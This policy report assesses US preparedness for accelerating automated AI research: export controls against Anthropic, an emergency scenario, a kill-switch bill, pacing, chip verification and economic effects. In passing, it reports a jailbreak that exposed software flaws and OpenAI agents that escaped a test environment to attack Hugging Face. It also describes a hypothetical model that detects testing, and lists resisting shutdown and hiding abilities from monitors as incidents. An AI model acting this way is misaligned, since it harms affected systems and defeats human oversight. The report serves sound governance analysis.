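The government's leverage over a company through procurement depends on how much the company needs its business. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and its research still sped up over the following months. By June it reportedly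 had half a dozen engineers working with the NSA, according to Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. This suggests that the government needed the models too much to give them up.

Agencies could make better use of procurement by requiring companies, in new contracts, to report sudden jumps in automated research. The requirement would have to be in place before an emergency, and it would not bind companies that sell nothing to the government.

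### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls are the only one of these powers that the government has used to make a frontier company withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5, which was on public sale, and the more capable Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic.

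Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the concern was a jailbreak that a tester had used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

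The administration described a much more serious problem. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The tester was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

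Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government's concern therefore had some basis, but this is far from enough to show that the government had to cut off users worldwide.

The two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. On June 26 the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the first letter (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had made security commitments and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government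 had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Another company would struggle to tell from that statement how to avoid a similar order.

### Was the order legal?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

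Both grounds are doubtful for an order this broad. The intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

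Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, thinks the order had an at least plausible legal basis, depending on what it controlled. The basis is strongest for a model's weights, which are technology that someone could send abroad. A customer who types a question never receives the weights, but dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. A ban on all access is the hardest to defend, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers.

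A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The order's withdrawal probably left little for a court to decide, so that argument is still largely untested. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that the government would lose, because courts give the government a good deal of leeway on national security. The export control statute also exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agency decisions.

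### Speed and arbitrariness

The June order shows that the government can stop public use of a frontier model within an evening. The department could act this quickly partly because it did not have to publish criteria, hold a hearing or explain itself in detail, but the lack of these requirements also made the order arbitrary. Other companies had models with similar hacking abilities, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. If officials really thought such restrictions were lawful and necessary, they should have applied them to many more models, as the Cato Institute argues. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made the order look like part of a feud.

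Anthropic had given the government a preview of the models before their release, so HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the new review process is. Other companies seem to have concluded that they should cooperate. On June 26 another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models to a small group of partners first.

The order would have worked much less well against automated research. If the department had sent the same letter about a model that a company used only internally, foreign researchers would have lost access, but American employees and the AI agents could have kept working. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so this might have slowed the work somewhat. It would also have removed some of the people supervising the agents, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out the researchers needed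 to fix the problem.

### Plans and rehearsals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the best early baseline for federal plans. It examines how the government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: loss of control during automated research, theft of a model, and help with biological weapons. It notes that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. Its ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside companies, a permanent emergency unit, written plans with triggers, and regular drills.

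Two years later, the government has started on only some of these, mainly through the Super Intelligence Force's reporting channel and the outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire. It has not published a plan that sets a trigger for responding to automated research.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee must forecast the development of AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, study what rivals are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee such systems. The forecasts could give officials some warning, but the committee's subject is the military's own use of AI. It has no authority to tell a company to slow its research, and its report is not an emergency plan for the rest of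 the government.

Federal officials have rehearsed some AI emergencies. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. It held another that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems. The exercises tested cooperation on cybersecurity, which would help with another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not what officials would do if a company's research accelerated without an attack.

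Chan and colleagues recommend war games about an intelligence explosion. The exercises they cite come from Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and the research institute RAND, all outside government. Officials who take part can learn a good deal about the problem. But only an exercise run by the government, with the people who would be on duty, would show whether the Commerce Department's lawyers can be reached at night.

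### Seventy-two hours

The following case adapts the automated research scenario from Wasil and colleagues. A company's previous model had sped up its research two- or threefold, and its new internal model appears to speed it up tenfold. The new model also seems to recognise when people are testing it. The times are invented, on the assumption that the company is fairly cooperative.

| Hour | What happens | Who could act | Where the chain could break |
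|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff notice the jump | The company's executives | No federal law requires them to pause or tell anyone |
| 4 | A worried researcher wants to alert the government | The researcher | The researcher does not know whom to call |
| 10 | Executives call CAISI and the task force | CAISI and Emil Michael, who runs the reporting channel | Each may think the other is in charge |
| 24 | Officials ask whether the jump is real | Testers at CAISI and the NSA | They have no agreed test for it, and the company's figures may be wrong |
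| 36 | The White House asks for options | Government lawyers | They have no list of lawful orders to start from |
| 48 | The Commerce Department sends an "is informed" letter | The company | Foreign staff lose access, but the research continues |
| 60 | The company offers to pause if its rivals do | The Attorney General, who must approve an antitrust defence | Nobody has drafted an agreement |
| 72 | The company says it has paused | Nobody with a clear duty to check | Officials cannot tell whether the chips are still doing research |

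At ten times the former pace, these three days would bring as much progress as a month used to. The country already copes with a month's progress every month, so the delay would be manageable if it ended with an order that worked. But officials would still be looking for such an order at the end of the third day. If they then negotiated for as long as they did with Anthropic in June, the company would meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in 180 days.

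It is also optimistic to assume that the company would call at hour 10. After June, its lawyers might advise it to check its figures for another week first, in case the government responded by cutting off its products. Michael has tried to make staying silent look riskier. According to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not work with the government. This may persuade some companies to call sooner, but it would work better if they knew which reports would lead to help and which would lead to a shutdown.

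### A power to switch models off

The most developed emergency power proposed so far is in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The government would have to verify that the company had carried out the order, inspecting the site if necessary.

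A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request, which is sensible in an emergency because the research could otherwise continue in the meantime. But the secretary would be reviewing their own order, and the request would be treated as denied if they did not answer within five days.

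The bill is poorly suited to an acceleration emergency. Its list of incidents does not include a tenfold jump in research speed, so the secretary would have to wait until the model misbehaved. The bill defines a covered company by the technology it sells or otherwise offers to outsiders, which may leave out a model that only the company's own staff use. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test, although the agents had plainly left the controlled environment by the time they broke in. Congress could fix these gaps with a few changes to the definitions.

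Supporters argue that such a power would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the problem of runaway agents will not be that simple to solve. A shutdown could also do harm, since hospitals or banks may depend on the model. The bill would require the secretary to consider this risk and to allow for milder steps, such as reducing the computing power a model can use or returning to an earlier version. For automated research, those steps would often be better than a full shutdown because they would keep customers' services running.

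### The danger of giving the president these powers

Presidents tend to find new uses for emergency laws. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) describes how administrations of both parties have used that act to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". The June order similarly stretched export controls. Neither case required a president to break the law openly, because vague wording gave officials enough discretion.

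Powers over AI could be more dangerous than powers over oil or steel. A president who wants to do something unlawful normally needs the cooperation of many officials, soldiers and engineers, some of whom may refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce how much human support someone needs to seize or consolidate power. A president who took control of the most capable models during an emergency would be able to replace reluctant people with AI.

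A power to stop research is safer than a power to take over a model and use it. Beall has said that the government should prepare options as drastic as nationalisation in case advanced AI threatens the constitutional order, though he presented nationalisation as an unwelcome last resort (Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). But nationalisation would give the executive control of the technology, and the executive may be the branch that threatens that order. It would also almost certainly need a new statute, because the old requisition power no longer exists.

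A president can still do harm with a power to stop research by using it against every company except a friendly one. Clear limits would make this harder. Congress could publish the criteria for stop orders and apply them to every company, require a court to review each order within days, and make orders expire after a few weeks unless Congress extended them. It could also forbid the government from using a model that the government had ordered a company to stop using. These limits would not stop a president willing to ignore the courts, but they would let company staff and officials see when an order was unlawful.

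The danger of abuse would remain even if the government were given no new powers. The export control system would still exist, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have to keep issuing private, one-off directives. Company executives would also keep making decisions that affect everyone, with little outside control. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

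### Grade: only talked about

The government's work on legal powers has not gone beyond talk. It has shown that it can act quickly against a public model, but it relied on a doubtful legal theory that would not cover most internal research. The Lieu-Moran bill is not law. Government lawyers may be privately working out which statutes would support the orders likely to be needed, which would raise the grade to "begun", but the administration has not announced any such work.

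A few lawyers could do the legal preparation in a few weeks. They could list the orders an official might want to give, note which statute supports each one and how a company would challenge it, and draft an information demand and an antitrust agreement ready for signature. Congress could also use the list to see which powers are missing.

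## Slowing automated AI research: thresholds, verification and China

An official who could lawfully order companies to slow automated research would still need to know when to do so and how to tell whether they obeyed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement released on July 28, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By August 2 the statement had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

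The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. A company that races while its rival slows down takes customers and staff from the rival, so both race even if both would prefer that both slow down. An agreement helps only if each side can check on the other and someone punishes cheating. In September the heads of rival companies called for restraint, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought their competing incentives could still make a slowdown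 unlikely.

The statement does not specify which research a slowdown would cover, how much slower that research should go, who would decide, or what would happen if China refused, so an agency could not enforce it. Fist and colleagues add that it gives no specific justification for its claims, including the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. Vague wording makes it easier to collect signatures, but it also means the signatories may want quite different things. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

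### Four designs

Four proposals are specific enough to compare. The Institute for Progress would act only when automated research crossed a risk threshold. Amodei set out a three-step plan in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, have proposed an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The most drastic proposal, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

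| Design | What triggers it | What it limits | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress's scheme | Research crosses a risk threshold set in advance | Computing power and staff for the riskiest automated research | Nobody yet, though CAISI would write the guidelines | Officials measure the threshold badly |
| Amodei's plan | A company finishes a new frontier model | Use of that model to build its successors, and later the overall pace | Outside evaluators first, then governments | Evaluators cannot punish anyone |
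| Data centre moratorium | Congress passes the bill | New AI data centres | The federal government | Research continues in existing data centres |
| Draft treaty | Countries sign it | Large-scale AI development, chip production and some research | Inspectors from member countries | Someone hides chips or refuses to sign |

### A threshold and its errors

Under the institute's scheme, experts would first specify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or making society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

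A company could exploit the word "safety". For example, research into monitoring AI agents may require a model that understands AI research very well, and the same model could speed up AI research. Someone would have to judge whether the company had really changed direction.

The harder problem is measurement. Suppose regulators compare each company's rate of progress with its 2025 rate every three months. If the ratio is 3 or more, the company has to move half of the chips that run automated research to other work. A company with 40,000 such chips would move 20,000. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

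At the spring check, one company's true ratio is 2, but the benchmarks happen to suit its newest model, so the measured ratio is 3.2. This false alarm diverts 20,000 chips to other work for three months. A rival's true ratio is 4, but its best model already scores close to the maximum on several tests, so the measured ratio is only 2.7. This is a missed alarm, and by the next check the rival has made another year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace.

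If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, each kind of mistake occurs in about 8 percent of checks. With five companies, all at a true ratio of 2, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be about 80 percent. Raising the threshold to 3.5 would cut the false alarm rate to under 2 percent per check, but checks would then miss a company at a true ratio of 4 24 percent of the time. Errors of this size are realistic, as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic shows.

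Regulators could reduce the damage from false alarms by making the first alarm trigger only an inspection, and moving the chips only if inspectors confirmed the reading. False alarms would also do fairly little damage under the institute's scheme, because the chips would still earn money or improve safety. A rule that shut the chips down would need a higher threshold, so it would miss more real accelerations.

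### A speed limit for new models

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now: AI has sped up its own development since about the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

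The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
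3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf does not think the industry should police itself, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and can only publish its findings or leave.

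*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's November sequel, asks for legislation with five elements, including a speed limit on self-improvement that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company may lengthen the wait over time. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

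A waiting period has a great advantage over a threshold because nobody has to measure the rate of progress. It also constrains research more tightly as research speeds up. Suppose each model takes 90 days to build with help from the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and cuts the pace by 13 percent, while a 60-day wait cuts it by 40 percent. If AI reduced the building time to 10 days, a company that did not wait could build 36 generations a year. The 14-day wait would limit it to 15, and the 60-day wait to 5.

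However, the rule does not limit how much better each generation can be. A company could also retrain an existing model every day and deny that the result was a new model. A law would need to define a new model by what it can do, which brings back part of the measurement problem.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even the best practices that Anthropic is promoting "woefully inadequate" and doubts that good engineering and moderate caution can make superintelligence safe. Someone who shares that doubt would want more than a delay of a few weeks per model.

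### Stopping construction or stopping superintelligence

The moratorium has support well beyond its sponsors. In July 2026, Guggenheim wrote in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the push for a moratorium was going mainstream among Democrats. According to the Institute for Progress, fourteen states are considering their own moratoriums, and New York has paused permits for very large data centres.

A halt to construction is poorly suited to slowing automated research. Frontier companies could keep improving their software on the chips they already have. If chips became scarce, a company might shift them from customers to research, the opposite of what the institute wants. It could also build abroad. The moratorium would slow progress most if AI research requires ever larger experiments, but the evidence on that is mixed.

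The treaty would go much further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system based on it, in which member countries would move AI chips into monitored buildings and give inspectors ongoing access. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were being used for, those chips would be switched off and monitored to make sure they stayed off. Chip factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop production.

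The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms could let someone build superintelligence with fewer chips. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that countries might want to ban methods for spreading training over many small sites, which would make violations harder to find. Enforcing such bans could involve automated reviews of researchers' code and even sting operations. Many people who want safer AI would reasonably object to a government policing science this way.

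A long pause also becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause when AI reached the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Suppose that when the pause begins, a secret project with a small share of one country's chips would need 40 months to overtake the frozen frontier. If the number of chips doubled every year and the project kept its share, that time would fall to 5 months after three years and little more than 5 weeks after five, leaving inspectors less and less time to catch it. Limits on new data centres would slow this down, so a moratorium makes more sense as part of a treaty that binds both countries than as an American law.

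### What inspectors can check

The US government may not need new technology to enforce a limit at home. A law could give inspectors access to a company's records and punish executives who lied to them. An agreement with China would be much harder to check, because neither country would let the other read its companies' code or copy their models.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of chips are what a country says they are, and that it is not using other chips in secret. In practice, they would have four jobs:

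1. **Count the chips.** New chips are fairly easy to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Existing chips are harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 percent, although it looked only for large sites.
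2. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. Electricity records offer another clue, but a country could put a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** Power meters can show roughly how hard they are working. Devices on the network can intercept the data that chips exchange, and inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Future chips could also keep secure logs of their own activity.
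4. **Talk to people.** Inspectors can interview staff and protect whistleblowers, while intelligence agencies look for evidence that a country is hiding.

Only the last of these methods could be ready with little preparation, and automation may weaken it. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and a secret shared by that many people is hard to keep. A largely automated project might involve far fewer people, though some would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

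The biggest gap in verification for pacing is in determining what kind of work chips are doing. Baker and colleagues write that measurements such as power use may distinguish developing a model from using it, but are too coarse to separate permitted from forbidden kinds of either. AI agents that do research are finished models in use, like a chatbot that answers customers, so the two could look much the same from outside the building. The methods Baker and colleagues describe also cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and a company could run many useful experiments below that scale.

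A complete halt is easier to verify than a moderate slowdown. Inspectors can cut the power to a data center and confirm that it stays off, but they cannot yet confirm that the chips in a running one are serving hospitals rather than designing the next model. Fist and colleagues warn that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Anyone who opposes a full pause therefore has a good reason to fund verification research.

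### How long it would take to build

Engineers know roughly what they need, but most of it has no working prototype. They would have to design the sensors and network devices, have skilled attackers try to fool them, and then manufacture and install them. Giving every AI chip its own sensor would require millions of devices. Installing one per server rack would be much quicker but less precise.

Developing AI verification will probably take years, although a small pilot could come sooner. The Institute for Progress uses Project Vela as its model, in which the Pentagon's research agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The agency began work on it in 1959, and the first satellites went up in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere took effect. AI verification starts with far fewer resources. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world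 work on the technical side.

In August the institute wrote that no organisation had a mandate to make the technology deployable in time. It wants CAISI and the industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would award grants, lend researchers expensive hardware and build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could check. A cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated.

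These are proposals, and there is no sign of a dedicated federal programme. The institute recommends that the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation set up research programmes on AI verification, which suggests that neither had one. The government could fund this research without a new act of Congress. A 2010 law lets federal agencies run prize competitions with privately donated prizes, and a National Science Foundation initiative called X-Labs supports technical work that universities and companies cannot easily do.

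### The talks with China

After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's second essay praises the hotline in a footnote. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if runaway American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, but it does not limit what either country may build.

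The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

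None of these accounts mentions a limit on automated research or a way to check compliance with one. Either government could claim to keep AI "always under human control" by having one manager approve each new model, though the phrase arguably rules out a fully automated loop in which AI systems design their successors. Neither government has said how the other could verify its compliance.

The dialogue could still become useful. The institute wants American and Chinese officials to use it to write joint guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification methods each side would accept. Neither step would require them to trust each other or promise to slow down. Companies from both countries set a modest precedent in 2024, when they signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

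### The case against slowing down

President Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, and most Republicans in Congress have followed, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The administration has a serious argument that if the United States slows down and China does not, the most powerful AI may end up with an authoritarian government. Nobody can yet verify a Chinese promise to slow down too. A late slowdown could be especially damaging, because China could catch up just as the models became most powerful. Delay would also postpone medical and economic benefits and give officials a power they might abuse. On this view, the United States should stay well ahead and keep the option of slowing down later, while it still has a lead.

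Export controls are the main tool for staying ahead of China. Computing power is easier to control than ideas, and the institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. In August, the institute put the American lead in AI capabilities at about eight months. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures against the copying of American models, could in the best case extend that lead to more than two years.

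This alternative has its own weakness, because Chinese companies get around much of the 50- to 100-fold advantage that the United States and its allies have in making AI computing power. They buy some powerful chips that the administration has approved for sale, such as Nvidia's H200. They also obtain smuggled chips, order chips from foreign factories through intermediaries, and rent American chips in foreign data centres. The White House has asserted that a Chinese company trained a leading model, Kimi K3, on rented chips in Thailand. The MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act would close some of these gaps, and Amodei supports all three bills.

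The lead may also have shrunk. On December 3, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The size of the lead largely determines how cautious the United States can be on its own. In the earlier example, a company builds a new model every 90 days. If Chinese developers kept working at full pace, a 14-day wait before each model would use up an eight-month lead in about five years and a three-month lead in 22 months. A 60-day wait would use up the eight-month lead in 20 months and the three-month lead in less than 8 months.

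So even a country that refuses to fall behind could adopt a short waiting period now, while a long one would require either a bigger lead or an agreement with China. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese companies improve their models partly by training on the outputs of American ones. If new American models came out later, Chinese progress might slow too.

Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Export controls and pacing are therefore complements, since a larger lead allows more time for safety work. But the lead helps with safety only if someone is willing to give up part of it by slowing down. A government that tries to protect every month of its lead will not slow down when it is eight months ahead, and may not when it is two years ahead.

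A lead in AI also does not protect a country against an accident at home. If the main danger is that a company loses control of its own models, the leading country will face it first. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

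The administration is right that a long slowdown by the United States alone would be risky. But that does not justify neglecting verification, because one of the administration's main reasons for refusing to slow down is that the United States has no way to check on China.

### Grade: only talked about

No federal agency has announced that it is drafting thresholds for automated research or paying for prototypes of inspection technology. Either would be enough to say that preparation has "begun". American officials could use the hotline and the dialogue to raise the subject with China, but they have not announced any plan to do so.

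Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after it finishes its next frontier model, it will not use the model to build a successor. As a small first trial, CAISI could ask to send a few inspectors to test whether they could confirm this from the company's logs, chips and staff interviews. If they failed even with the company's help, they would learn what to fix before anyone relied on such checks in China.

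## Preparing the economy and public finances for very fast growth

If automated AI research works as well as its most optimistic supporters hope, the federal government will have to tax, borrow and support the unemployed in an economy that changes faster than any it has managed before. At 2 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 35 years and is 22 percent higher after ten years. At 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, output doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as high after ten years.

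A government could err by spending money in expectation of a boom that never comes, or by leaving millions of people without an income in a country that could easily afford to help them.

### How automated research could raise growth

AI systems that do research could work on batteries, drugs and robots as well as on AI, and they could far outnumber human researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that companies could also use the same systems to produce goods and services directly.

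Davidson and colleagues model the economy as a network in which research in one field makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which make computing cheaper, which helps researchers write better software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and that research raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

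The technological and economic loops together can make improvements grow from round to round even if neither loop could do so alone, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology leads, through the technological loop, to another 0.6 percent, which leads to another 0.36 percent, and so on. The total levels off at 2.5 percent. If the economic loop alone returned 0.5 percent for every 1 percent, the total would level off at 2 percent. With both loops operating, each 1 percent leads to another 1.1 percent, so every round is bigger than the last.

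Growth could therefore become explosive even if r, the returns to research effort in AI software, were somewhat below 1. But the economic loop works through sales, factories and construction, so an explosion that depended on it would probably take longer than one inside an AI company and give officials more warning.

The effect on wages is unclear. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would sharply reduce workers' share of income. Wages could still rise if output grew enough to make up for the smaller share. That would depend partly on how scarce natural resources became.

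### Why growth might stay ordinary

For output to double every two and a half years, the country would need to double its machines, buildings and power plants about as often, unless it found ways to use them much more efficiently. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres completed by 2032 will need 183 gigawatts of power. If they drew that much around the clock, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, well over a third of the electricity the country uses now. Power, transmission lines and suitable sites have become as important to the expansion of AI as better models and chips.

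Research also has limits that more researchers cannot remove. A thousand AI scientists cannot make a five-year clinical trial finish in two days. An article from Epoch AI argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do the pieces at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that this remains possible however many researchers there are. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

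Some work may always need people, because customers want a human carer or the law requires a human judge. This can slow growth across the whole economy even if AI does everything else well, because people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap. Suppose one sector accounts for 10 percent of spending and grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1.5 percent. The economy then grows by about 4.4 percent. If the fast sector's products become so cheap that its share of spending falls to 3 percent, the economy grows by only about 2.4 percent, even though the sector is still growing by 30 percent a year. Something similar happened to farming, which became far more productive and now makes up about 1 percent of the American economy.

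Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known sceptical estimate. He multiplied the share of work that AI could affect (about 20 percent) by the share of that work that companies would find worth automating within ten years (23 percent) and by the average cost saving (about 14 percent). The result is a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

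The method is sound for a technology that makes existing tasks cheaper, but the inputs are out of date. Its estimates of cost savings came from early experiments with chatbots, which could not do a day's work by themselves. If AI could take over 80 percent of all work at half the cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 40 percent, or about 3.4 percent a year over ten years. Even a very large one-off saving does not make growth explosive. That would require AI to keep finding new improvements at an increasing rate, a possibility that Acemoglu's formula omits and that is central to Davidson and colleagues' model.

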